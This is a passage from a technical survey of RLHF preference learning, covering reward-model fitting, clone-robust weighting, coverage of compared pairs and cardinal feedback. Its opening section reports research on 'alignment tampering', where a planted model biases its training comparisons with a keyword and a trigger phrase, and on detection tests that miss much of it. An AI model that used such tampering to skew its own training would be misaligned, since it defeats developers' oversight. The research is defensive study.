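Hahm and colleagues tried to correct the bias by repeating RLHF with fresh comparisons. After each round, they sampled answers from the best model so far, had GPT-4.1 rank them, added the results to the dataset and trained again from the initial model. The bias still grew quickly in rounds two and three, and its growth didn't slow substantially until round five. By then the best models used "AI" in nearly every answer, so most of the added pairs had the keyword in both answers and gave no evidence for or against it. The share of pairs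 in which only the winner had the keyword fell from 41% to 17%. Quality also improved more slowly in round five.

Three reward models designed to resist exploitation fared little better. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, but all of them learned from the same tampered comparisons. PPO training with WARM produced a policy that always used the keyword and beat the initial model more than 90% of the time. InfoRM is designed to discard information that does not help predict the labels, but the keyword did help predict them. It limited the bias to 59%, but the win rate was only 64%. RRM adds artificial pairs in which the loser is a good answer to a different prompt, so that traits unrelated to the prompt appear in both winning and losing answers. With RRM, the bias reached 67% and the win rate 70%. On pairs with similar content, InfoRM and WARM favored the keyword more often than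 the ordinary reward model.

The researchers also tried to detect tampering. They sampled 512 answers to each prompt and tested whether the answers formed separate high-reward and low-reward clusters. The test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the planted model and 2 of 200 for a normal one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", which could help an investigator find a trigger. But fewer than half of the flagged prompts contained the phrase, and the test missed 44% of all the prompts that contained it.

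### How copies of one answer change the rewards of others

A model can also distort the fitted reward by producing many versions of one answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that a language model's samples tend to cluster around a few answers, each paraphrased many times. The number of paraphrases depends on how the model samples and how developers filter the results, not only on what people prefer.

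*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows why this number matters. If the fit can give every answer its own reward and labelers compare every pair equally often, the standard fit ranks answers by their average win rate, which is how often labelers prefer an answer to the others in the pool. Extra copies would do no harm if one reward function explained everyone's choices. When labelers disagree, the fit may have to compromise between pairs, and it gives more weight to comparisons against answers that have more copies in the pool.

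Their case study uses the prompt "Describe Paris" and answers about romance, art or food. The following numbers come from an example with the same pattern of preferences, which they use in their proof:

- 40% of labelers like romance best, then art, then food.
- 30% like food best, then romance, then art.
- 30% like art best, then food, then romance.

Each step down a labeler's ranking lowers the reward by $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, so a labeler picks the better of two neighboring topics 91% of the time. Averaging over the three groups gives these win rates, where an answer counts as beating itself half of the time:

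| Answer | Against romance | Against art | Against food | Average | Average with a second food answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 50% | 64% | 45% | 53% | 51% |
| Art | 36% | 50% | 64% | 50% | 53% |
| Food | 55% | 36% | 50% | 47% | 48% |

With three answers, romance ranks first. Adding a second, identical food answer moves art into first place, because art usually beats food and romance usually loses to it, even though no labeler has changed their mind. Without a penalty on large rewards, the standard fit puts romance's reward about 0.12 above art's before the copy is added and about 0.10 below it afterwards. Strong optimization magnifies these small gaps. If the reference model produces romance and art equally often and $\tau$ is 0.05, the trained policy produces romance about 11 times as often as art before the copy is added, and art about 7 times as often as romance afterwards.

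### A fit that discounts near-duplicates

Procaccia and colleagues call near-duplicates approximate clones and define what it means for a method to withstand them. Let $M$ be any finite set of answers and $\delta$ any positive tolerance. The method is robust to approximate clones if there is always a distance $\varepsilon > 0$ such that adding an answer $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of some $x$ in $M$ gives

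$$|r'(x) - r'(x')| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad |r'(y) - r(y)| \le \delta \ \text{ for every } y \text{ in } M,$$

where $r$ is the reward fitted before the addition and $r'$ the reward fitted after it. The original and the copy must receive nearly the same reward, and nothing else may move much. The definition assumes that the comparisons show the population's true win rates both times, so the copy adds almost no information.

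The Paris example violates the second condition. The gap between romance and art changes by about 0.22, so at least one of the two rewards must move by about 0.11 or more, even though the copy is at distance zero. Developers can merge exact copies before fitting, but paraphrases are harder to handle. Any cutoff for merging them can again make the rewards jump, because a small change in wording can determine whether two answers are merged.

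The proposed repair weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers it represents. Represent answers as points in a space where similar texts lie close together. The weight $w(x)$ is the share of that space that lies closer to $x$ than to any other answer in the pool. The weighted fit minimizes

$$-\sum_{x,y \in M} w(x)\,w(y)\,P(x \succ y)\,\log \sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{x \in M} w(x)\,r(x)^2,$$

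where $P(x \succ y)$ is the observed share of labelers who prefer $x$ to $y$, and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large rewards.

For example, answers at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) of a unit square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last answer at (0.9,1) leaves the first two with 0.34 and 0.24. The original and its copy together get 0.42, only a little more than the original had alone. In the Paris example, if the three topics have equal weights and the two food answers split their topic's weight, the average win rates return to 53%, 50% and 47%.

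Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust if each labeler's reward changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two answers. A close copy then has almost the same win rates as the original and takes most of its weight from the original. The objective therefore changes little, and its minimum also moves little because the penalty keeps the objective curved. The proof allows the fitted rewards to move in proportion to the square root of the distance, so halving the allowed movement may require a copy four times as close.

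The condition on distance can fail in practice. Two medical answers that differ only in the dose may have similar text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content), even though every labeler would prefer the correct one. The weights also depend on which space of possible answers the designer chooses. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the method replaces the task of finding duplicates with that of deciding which answers count as close.

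In the case study, GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions of Paris and played the three groups of labelers. Procaccia and colleagues trained small neural networks on 1,000 comparisons, once with three topics (food, art and romance) and once with "restaurants" added as a near-copy of food. Adding it changed the topic with the highest reward under the standard fit from romance to art, while the rewards under the weighted fit stayed roughly the same. The researchers chose the labelers' preferences so that copies would matter, and they draw no conclusion about how often this happens in real datasets. The theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair, but a newly generated answer may appear in only one. The researchers suggest grouping similar answers first, so that each group has more comparisons.

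Methods that avoid fitting a single reward do not necessarily solve the problem. A maximal lottery, for example, picks an answer at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other lottery beats it on average in majority comparisons. Halpern and colleagues note that adding exact copies of an answer does not affect the lottery, but adding approximate copies can, however close they are to the original.

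### Comparing the remedies

Developers can weaken a model's influence over the options by collecting answers from several models. If other models write good answers without the keyword, the comparisons can separate quality from bias. But a mixed pool can create a new link between an answer's quality and the model that wrote it. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used direct preference optimization to train six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The source of the answers made little difference on general tasks, but the models resisted harmful requests best when both answers in each pair came from the model being trained and a reward model picked the better one. Answers pooled from six or eleven models gave worse results, and pairing a stronger model's answer, as the winner, with the trained model's own answer was worse still.

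Wang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could easily distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones in one such dataset, which paired GPT-4o's answers with the trained model's own. The training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, which suggests that the model learned superficial differences in style instead of safety. The study did not test whether a mixed pool removes a planted bias, so it does not rule out that use. But it shows that variety alone is not enough, and that developers should check whether labelers' choices correlate with the source of an answer.

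Matching pairs on quality addresses alignment tampering more directly. If two answers are equally good and only one mentions "AI", their rewards differ only by $w_k$, so comparing them identifies the weight that the mixed pairs could not. GPT-4.1's preference for answers without the keyword suggests that such pairs would have taught the reward model to penalize it. Hahm and colleagues did not test this fix. They removed the link between bias and quality by changing the model's answers, not the selection of pairs. A developer would also have to know which trait to vary, which is difficult when the bias is hidden. Even a corrected reward model would favor the biased answers if the policy wrote no other good ones.

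Weighting by similarity corrects for the number of copies but not for alignment tampering. In the keyword example, it might change how much the good and poor answers count, but the good ones would still win every mixed comparison and contain "AI". It could also make matched pairs less effective. Two answers that differ only in a keyword are likely to be close together, so the weighted fit would discount both and give them nearly the same reward. A developer who wants to use both repairs needs a measure of distance that is small between paraphrases but not between answers that differ in the unwanted trait.

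## Comparisons that were never made

Even when the pool of answers is good, labelers never compare most of the pairs in it. A hundred answers to one prompt form 4,950 pairs, and developers usually pay for labels on only a few. The reward model predicts the rest, and how well it does so depends on which pairs labelers saw.

### Connected and unconnected answers

Comparing A with B and C with D doesn't show whether A is better than C. If labelers prefer A to B and C to D 73% of the time, rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 for A, B, C and D fit those preferences perfectly. Rewards of 1, 0, 11 and 10 fit equally well, and so do 11, 10, 1 and 0. Collecting more labels on the same two pairs would not help the developer choose among them.

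A set of comparisons is connected if a chain of compared pairs links any two answers. If every answer has its own free reward and the Bradley-Terry model holds, unlimited data identify all reward differences only when the comparisons are connected.

One link is enough with unlimited data, but if the link has few labels, predictions that depend on it can be imprecise. Suppose a developer buys 10,000 labels: 4,900 comparing A with B, 4,900 comparing C with D, and 200 comparing B with C. If all three comparisons are close, the standard error of a fitted gap is about $2/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels on that pair. This is 0.03 for the A–B and C–D gaps and 0.14 for the B–C gap. Any prediction comparing A or B with C or D relies on the B–C gap, so its standard error is at least 0.14.

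Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, turn this idea into a number that also works for neural networks. Take two reward functions $f$ and $g$ that the model could learn, and let $h = f - g$. Their connectivity degree is

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[(h(x,y)-h(x,y'))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim Q}\big[h(x,y)\big]},$$

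where $Q$ is the distribution of answers on which the reward model will have to perform. The numerator measures how much the two functions disagree about the pairs that labelers compared, and the denominator how much they disagree about the answers that matter. If two functions agree on every compared pair but differ elsewhere, $\lambda$ is zero and the data cannot decide between them. The upper bound on the squared error of the fitted gaps is proportional to $1/\lambda$.

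In the example with four equally important answers, $\lambda$ is 0 without the link between B and C. It is 0.08 when 2% of the labels go to that link, 0.78 when a third do, and 2.67 when labelers compare all six pairs equally often. Raising that link's share from 2% to a third therefore makes the error bound ten times smaller, with no extra labels.

### How a reward model fills the gaps

Many RLHF datasets contain only two answers per prompt, so no comparison links any other possible answer to those two. A neural reward model still scores the other answers, using features that answers to many prompts share.

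Suppose responses A and B differ only in accuracy, and C and D only in length. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, these two comparisons identify the weights on accuracy and length. If A and C differ only in those two respects, the learner can now work out which is better, although nobody compared them. This assumes that a difference in accuracy is worth the same between A and C as between A and B. If A also contains a joke and C does not, the labels provide no evidence about what the joke is worth. The network will still give it some value, based on its pretraining and the fitting procedure.

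Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) state in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* that comparisons cannot identify any change to the model's parameters that leaves the reward difference in every compared pair the same. Nearly identical answers are a common cause of this problem, because comparing them tests almost no features.

### Coverage when the policy changes

Coverage is how well the compared outputs span the outputs that a trained policy might produce. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features $\phi(x,y)$, Han and colleagues' condition amounts to requiring some $\mu > 0$ such that, for every combination of features $v$ that comparisons could identify,

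$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\Big[\big(v^\top(\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y'))\big)^2\Big] \ \ge\ \mu\,\lVert v\rVert^2.$$

In other words, the compared pairs must differ noticeably in every respect that could affect the reward.

Poor coverage may not show up until training changes the policy. Suppose that in 1% of 10,000 compared pairs, one answer cites a source and the other doesn't. The weight on citing sources then depends on about 100 labels and has a standard error of about 0.2. A test on similar pairs would hardly detect an error of that size, because so few of them differ in whether the answers cite sources. But if the fit overestimates the weight by 0.2 and $\tau$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of citing a source by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The policy now writes many answers of a kind labelers rarely judged. New comparisons of its outputs can correct the error, as long as some outputs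 cite sources and others don't.

Pukdee and colleagues measured connectivity on real data. They trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four public preference datasets, using text representations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then tested all four models on UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions.

| Training data | Average reward gap | Connectivity to the test data (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
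|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, emphasize safety and had the lowest accuracy. But connectivity doesn't fully explain the ranking. HH-RLHF has almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF but slightly lower accuracy, and UltraFeedback has lower connectivity than SHP but higher accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues attribute UltraFeedback's advantage over SHP to larger reward gaps, which small estimation errors are less likely to reverse. Four datasets are too few to test that explanation. Another reward model also supplied the test labels, so accuracy here means agreement with that model, not with people.

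In a more controlled simulation with 16 items, low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Deliberately raising connectivity helped only when the true rewards were far enough apart. None of these experiments trained a policy and tracked it as it moved away from the data, where coverage matters most.

### What the fit recovers when the model is wrong

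If no reward function can reproduce people's choices, a Bradley-Terry fit returns a compromise that depends on which pairs labelers compared most often. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, apart from constants, the fit minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\omega(y \succ y' \mid x)\ \big\|\ \sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big],$$

where $\omega$ is the true probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$, and the KL term measures how far the model's prediction is from it. A pair that labelers compare ten times as often counts ten times as much.

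The effect appears in the first section's example, where A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time each, but A beats C only 60% of the time. The table gives the best fit for different numbers of labels on the pair A and C, with the other two pairs labeled equally often.

| Labels on A and C, relative to each other pair | Fitted gap between A and C | Predicted: A beats B | Predicted: A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
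| One-tenth | 1.74 | 70% | 85% |
| Equal | 0.93 | 61% | 72% |
| Ten times | 0.48 | 56% | 62% |

People's preferences are the same in every row. If the reference model produces A and C equally often and $\tau$ is 0.5, the trained policy produces A about 33 times as often as C in the first row, but only 2.6 times as often in the last. Sampling different pairs can even change which answer ranks first, as the second food answer did in the Paris example.

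More data of the same kind does not remove the misfit. In one simulation, Pukdee and colleagues generated choices that no reward function could reproduce and fitted a model to 131,072 of them. The model's predicted probabilities were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points when the choices followed the Bradley-Terry model. The fitted rewards were about equally close to the best compromise in both cases.

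The researchers also show when the problem cannot arise. If each prompt's winners come from one distribution $p_+$ and its losers come independently from another, $p_-$, Bradley-Terry fits exactly, with reward $\log(p_+/p_-)$. The fit may not be exact when someone creates the winner by editing the loser, because the two are then not independent.

However, a reward that fits the data exactly can still be a bad one. If a strong model writes all the winners and a weak model writes all the losers, $\log(p_+/p_-)$ measures how much more likely the strong model was than the weak one to write the answer. The reward therefore also favors the strong model's quirks of style, as in the safety dataset that paired GPT-4o's answers with those of the model being trained.

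### When people's preferences affect which options they see

The calculations so far assume that the people who judged one set of options resemble those who judged another. An app that chooses which options each user sees can break this assumption. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a food delivery app with a sushi place, Aki, and a pizzeria, Bella Napoli. Half of the users prefer sushi and half prefer pizza. The app adds Chiyo, an expensive sushi restaurant that nobody orders from, and shows it to 90% of the sushi lovers but only 10% of the pizza lovers.

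Among users who see only the first two restaurants, 10% choose Aki, compared with 90% of those who see all three. The difference arises because the app showed the longer list to people who already liked sushi. Nobody's choice depends on whether Chiyo is there, though an analyst might wrongly conclude that Chiyo works as a decoy and makes Aki look attractive. Wang proves that any pattern of choices could come from people with consistent preferences if the assignment of options can depend on those preferences.

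The data still limit what share of everyone would choose Aki from all three. Half of the users saw this list and 90% of them chose Aki, which makes 45% of all users. Another 5% saw the list and chose something else. With no information about the other half, all of them might choose Aki or none of them might, so the share lies between 45% and 95%. In general, if a share $\mu$ of people see an option set and a share $\rho$ of those choose $a$, the share $\rho^*$ of everyone who would choose $a$ satisfies

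$$\mu\rho \ \le\ \rho^* \ \le\ 1-\mu(1-\rho).$$

Choices from the shorter list narrow the range if people are rational, meaning that each person has a fixed ranking and picks the highest-ranked option available. Of the half who saw only two restaurants, 90% chose Bella Napoli over Aki. These people, 45% of all users, would not choose Aki from the longer list either, so the upper limit falls from 95% to 50%. The lower limit stays at 45%, because the few who chose Aki from the shorter list might choose Chiyo from the longer one.

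The same reasoning shows that exactly 50% of users would choose Aki from the shorter list. The 45% who chose Aki from all three also prefer it to Bella Napoli, and another 5% chose Aki from the shorter list. The remaining 50% chose Bella Napoli from one list or the other. Adding Chiyo therefore cannot increase Aki's share, so the apparent decoy effect disappears.

Wang's general rule bounds the share of people who would choose $a$ from a set $A$. The lower limit is the share who chose $a$ from a set containing all of $A$. The upper limit is the share left after excluding everyone who chose another member of $A$ when $a$ was available. No method can give a narrower range without further assumptions.

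These limits are useful only if many people see each option set. If 1% of people see a set and 90% of them choose $a$, that set alone puts the share between 0.9% and 99.9%. Only one labeler may see a given pair of answers in an RLHF dataset, so the range would usually be too wide to help. Developers who control the assignment can more simply assign pairs to labelers at random, so that the observed share estimates the share in the whole group of labelers. The limits are more relevant to feedback from users whose options a recommender system selected.

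Stronger assumptions can give an exact answer. Suppose the app uses the same rule in several cities, and its chance of showing someone a list depends only on what that person would choose from it. In the first city, 5% of users see the short list and choose Aki, and 45% see it and choose Bella Napoli. In a second city, the figures are 6% and 36%. Let $t_a$ and $t_b$ be 1 divided by the chance that the app shows the short list to someone who would choose Aki or Bella Napoli from it. Because everyone would choose one or the other,

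$$0.05\,t_a + 0.45\,t_b = 1, \qquad 0.06\,t_a + 0.36\,t_b = 1.$$

The solution is $t_a = 10$ and $t_b = 10/9$, so the app shows the short list to 10% of those who would choose Aki and 90% of those who would choose Bella Napoli. In the second city, $0.06 \times 10 = 60\%$ of people prefer Aki, although only 14% of those who saw the short list chose Aki. The method needs at least as many cities as options on the list, and preferences must differ enough between cities. It fails if the app uses different rules in different cities, for example in an experiment.

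### Which questions a set of choices can answer

Even with random assignment and honest, error-free choices, the option sets a researcher offers limit what the researcher can learn from the choices. For example, when someone picks the best of four texts, the researcher learns that this person ranks it above the other three, but not how they rank those three.

Kumar (2026), in *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments*, studies a stricter problem in which a researcher wants to learn one fact about a person's ranking and nothing else, perhaps to protect the person's privacy. The fact divides all possible rankings into types. A collection of option sets identifies the types if two rankings lead to the same choices exactly when they belong to the same type.

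Offering three options, $x$, $y$ and $z$, all at once identifies only the person's favorite, while offering each pair identifies the full ranking. But no collection of option sets reveals only whether $y$ is the worst. To distinguish the ranking $x, y, z$ from $x, z, y$, the researcher has to offer $y$ against $z$, because the person would choose $x$ from any set that contains it. That choice also distinguishes $y, z, x$ from $z, y, x$, although $y$ is not the worst in either ranking.

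Kumar gives a complete test for larger numbers of options. Two rankings are neighbors if they differ only by a swap of two adjacent options. Each type must form a connected group of neighbors, and the swaps that cross from one type to another must follow patterns that real choices can produce. For instance, if the choices detect a swap of $y$ and $z$ below $x$, they must also detect the same swap above $x$. When the types pass the test, a unique smallest collection of option sets identifies them, and every other collection that does so contains it.

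The result limits which shortlists are identifiable. Suppose a person may reject every product in favor of an outside option, and a researcher wants an unranked list of acceptable products. The list must not leave out a product that the person prefers to one on it, must include at least one product if any is acceptable, and must treat all products alike. The only identifiable lists that meet these conditions are the favorite acceptable product alone and all the acceptable products. Asking for the best two out of four, or for everything acceptable if fewer than two are, always reveals either extra information or too little.

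Extra information is usually welcome when training a reward model, so this restriction matters less than it would in a survey about private topics. A developer who wants the best two of four replies can ask for all six pairwise comparisons and ignore what they don't need. Kumar's result also assumes that each person has a strict ranking and never makes a mistake.

### Choosing which pairs to label

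Generating answers is cheap and labeling them is expensive, so Han and colleagues suggest generating many answers and labeling only the most informative pairs. They study direct preference optimization, where the final policy falls short of the best one by an amount that depends on the choice of pairs mainly through

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of labels. The matrix $\Sigma_D$ measures how much the selected pairs reveal about each parameter, and $\Sigma_D^{\dagger}$ is its inverse over the directions that comparisons can identify. The matrix $I$ measures how strongly each parameter affects the policy. The researchers prove upper and lower bounds proportional to this quantity, so under their assumptions no method of learning from the same pairs can do better by more than a constant factor.

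For example, suppose an error in the weight on accuracy is nine times as harmful as an equal error in the weight on tone, and each comparison tests only one of them. If a share $q$ of the $n$ labels goes to accuracy, the quantity to minimize is $(9/q + 1/(1-q))/n$. An equal split gives $20/n$, while putting three-quarters of the labels on accuracy gives $16/n$, so the second split needs 20% fewer labels for the same result.

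The best design depends on the true parameters, which nobody knows before collecting labels. Han and colleagues use the reference model's parameters instead, and prove that the resulting loss is limited when these are close to the true ones. In simulations, this design did almost as well as one based on the true parameters and better than picking pairs at random. Picking pairs according to how often the reference model produces each answer did worst. The simulated reference models produced a few answers much more often than the others, so this rule compared the same few answers repeatedly.

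The researchers then tested the method on language models:

- Film reviews. They trained GPT-2-large to write positive reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Their method chose 175 of 1,000 prompts, each with one pair of answers, or chose one pair from eight answers to each of 175 prompts. In both cases, the trained model achieved a better balance between reward and drift from the reference model than with arbitrary pairs.
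- Helpful and harmless answers. They trained Pythia-2.8B on 50% or 60% of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's HH dataset. GPT-4.1 judged the results on 500 test prompts, and the selected pairs gave a higher win rate than the baseline at all three sampling temperatures.

The second test is less convincing because its baseline used the first pairs in the dataset instead of a random sample, so the order of the data could explain part of the gain. The test also selected from pairs that already had labels. Both models are small, and neither test collected new human judgments.

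Han and colleagues choose all the pairs before labeling starts, but pairs can also be chosen in rounds, using the answers so far. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) tested this on 100 simulated items, judging each method by the correlation between its estimates and the items' true values. The best method, Swiss InfoGain, uses a pairing format from chess tournaments. After each round, it updates the items' scores and pairs items whose contest looks most uncertain, as measured by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted chance that the first item wins.

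Swiss InfoGain used just under 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairs with a Bradley-Terry fit needed more than 17,500 to beat it, which the researchers describe as an 86% gain in efficiency. Comparing every pair repeatedly and counting wins needed more than 15,000, a gain of 83%. The paper gives a budget of about 550 comparisons for most methods in an earlier test, but both percentages match the 2,500 figure. The simulation involved no language model or neural reward model, so it did not test whether the savings hold when a network generalizes across answers. Labelers also have to wait for new pairs between rounds.

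Uncertain contests are informative if the Bradley-Terry model is right, but choosing them can hide evidence that it is wrong. Suppose A, B and C from the earlier example start with equal numbers of labels on each pair. The fitted model's prediction is most certain for A against C, so a rule that always picks the most uncertain contest will skip that pair and collect more labels on the other two. As those labels accumulate, the predicted chance that A beats C rises towards 88%, although the true figure is 60%, and the pair looks even less worth checking. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos's simulation could not reveal this problem, because every item had a single true value that explained all its contests. A developer can guard against it by reserving some labels for randomly chosen pairs and checking the model's predictions on them.

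## Strength of preference, which rankings leave out

Even if labelers compared every pair of answers honestly and without mistakes, each comparison would record only which answer is better, not by how much. Economists call such feedback ordinal, and call feedback that also gives the size of the difference cardinal. Ordinal feedback would be enough if everyone agreed and a developer could give every prompt its best answer. The size of the difference matters when improving the answer to one prompt makes the answer to another worse, or when an answer that pleases some people displeases others.

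### Trading one prompt against another

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two models on three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B has slightly better style on the other two, worth 0.2 each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is better overall by 99.6.

One proof shows that no training algorithm that sees only ordinal comparisons can always choose the best available model. Suppose two models differ on just two prompts, and each model is better on one of them. One developer cares more about the first prompt and another cares more about the second, so they want different models. But they agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so the algorithm gets the same labels from both and returns the same model, which is wrong for one of them. The proof concerns a single developer's preferences,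 so it doesn't depend on disagreement between labelers.

The Bradley-Terry model is supposed to recover strength of preference from how often labelers choose each answer. Whitfill and Slocum reply that people almost always reject both obvious spelling mistakes and dangerous medical advice, so the choice frequencies are nearly the same even though the stakes are very different. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair.

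*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) studies how much a developer can lose this way. In the paper's theory, a pretrained model already has a fixed set of strategies for answering, and further training only decides which strategy handles which prompt. The model cannot tell all prompts apart, so one strategy has to serve many of them. Each prompt then resembles a voter who ranks the strategies. The table adds numbers to one of the paper's examples, in which one strategy must handle three prompts.

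| Strategy | Utility on prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

C has the highest total but isn't the best strategy for any single prompt, and standard RLHF chooses A. If C's utilities were 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, its total would be 1.3 and A would be the right choice. Every ranking would stay the same, so an algorithm given only rankings must get one of the two cases wrong.

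Zhao and colleagues prove a general version for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. For some utility function, the best attainable model always beats the trained one by a factor of at least order $\sqrt{|S|}$, where $|S|$ is the number of strategies. The result requires far more prompts than strategies or internal categories into which the model sorts prompts. The proof divides the prompts into groups that every trainable model treats almost alike, then uses a construction from voting theory to give the groups different favorite strategies. The model cannot be tailored to each group, and the rankings do not show which group has the most to gain.

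Random errors in the labels can reveal strength of preference, but only if the learner knows how the errors depend on it. Suppose the chance of choosing an answer with utility $u_1$ over one with utility $u_2$ is $u_1/(u_1+u_2)$. Doubling both utilities leaves this chance unchanged, so the learner cannot use the errors to tell a high-stakes prompt from a low-stakes one. The worst-case factor then grows in proportion to $|S|$.

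These are worst cases, and a developer's actual goals may be easier to serve. Zhao and colleagues think reasoning is a practical example of the problem. Going back to check earlier steps wastes time on easy problems but helps on hard ones, much like strategy C. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct one that did not. Gemini 2.0 Pro, a Google model standing in for a labeler, chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of pairs. Because both answers in each pair were correct, the test left out cases where checking determines whether the answer is right. It also had no human labelers.

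A little cardinal feedback can greatly reduce the loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that asking a number of cardinal questions proportional to $\log^2|S|$ keeps the worst-case factor below a constant, however many strategies there are.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

To collect cardinal feedback, Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers for the most they would hypothetically pay to get the better of two answers instead of the worse one. Five labelers judged more than 25,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset and Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. Some labels were multiples of a reference improvement instead of amounts of money. The labelers reported that naming an amount made each judgment take about 6–10% longer.

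If $w_i$ is the stated value of moving from answer $y_i$ to answer $y_i'$, the reward model minimizes

$$\sum_i \big(r(x_i,y_i') - r(x_i,y_i) - w_i\big)^2.$$

With enough accurate data, this recovers the reward differences without inferring them from choice frequencies. The experiments used a version of direct preference optimization with the same squared error.

In one experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could say which model they preferred overall. Training on payments favored the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary direct preference optimization. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on payments favored the preferred model 92% of the time.

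Another experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the labels from all five people.

| Measure | Ordinal labels | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks two answers as the labeler did | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

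The model trained on payments did better where more was at stake and worse on style, as the theory predicts. But both models were close to chance at predicting the labelers' choices overall, and the paper gives no error bars for these results. Training on labels simulated with a reward model gave a bigger gain, with an average reward 50% higher than under ordinal training. Those labels had no human noise, so the result shows what accurate cardinal feedback could achieve but not whether labelers can provide it.

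### A strong minority against a weak majority

Strength also matters within a single prompt when people disagree. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B by a reward gap of 2, while 40% prefer B by a gap of 8. Social welfare, the average of everyone's utility, is higher for B by 2, because

$$0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 8 = -2.$$

If each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, the share of comparisons that A wins is

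$$0.6\,\sigma(2) + 0.4\,\sigma(-8) \approx 0.53.$$

The standard fit therefore gives A a reward about 0.11 higher than B's. If the reference model produces the two answers equally often and $\tau$ is 0.1, the trained policy produces A about three times as often as B.

The minority's strong preference barely affects the data. If the 40% preferred B by only 2, A would win 58% of comparisons. Raising their gap to 8 lowers A's share to 53%. Raising it to 80 has almost no further effect, because people who already choose B nearly every time cannot choose it much more often.

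Collecting more labels would not help either, because a population in which everyone prefers A by 0.11 gives the same 53%. In that population, however, A is better on average. Halpern and colleagues explain that populations with the same choice rates but different average preferences exist whenever the curve linking reward gaps to choice probabilities is not a straight line.

### What the pooled fit computes

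The reward model in this example has no input for the labeler's group. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such information hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the model. It also includes the instructions a labeler followed and random lapses of judgment.

In one hypothetical example, a chatbot helps students with college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. Most users gain a little, while the students who need the grant to afford college lose a lot.

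As in the Paris example, the standard fit ranks answers by their average win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this holds for every kind of hidden context, and they call the win rate the Borda count. For a set $\mathcal{A}$ of answers, it is

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b),$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen labeler prefers $a$ to $b$. The name comes from an election rule that gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it.

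Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, a small change in any one reward cannot improve the likelihood, so the average win rate the model predicts for each answer must equal the observed one. The predicted rate rises with the answer's reward, so an answer with a higher observed rate must have a higher reward.

The Borda count follows the majority when there are only two answers, but with more it can favor a minority's choice, depending on how many other answers people rank between that choice and the majority's. Suppose 60% of people rank four answers A, B, C, D and 40% rank them B, C, D, A, and nobody makes mistakes. B wins with a Borda count of 0.725 to A's 0.575, although most people prefer A and A would win if C and D were removed.

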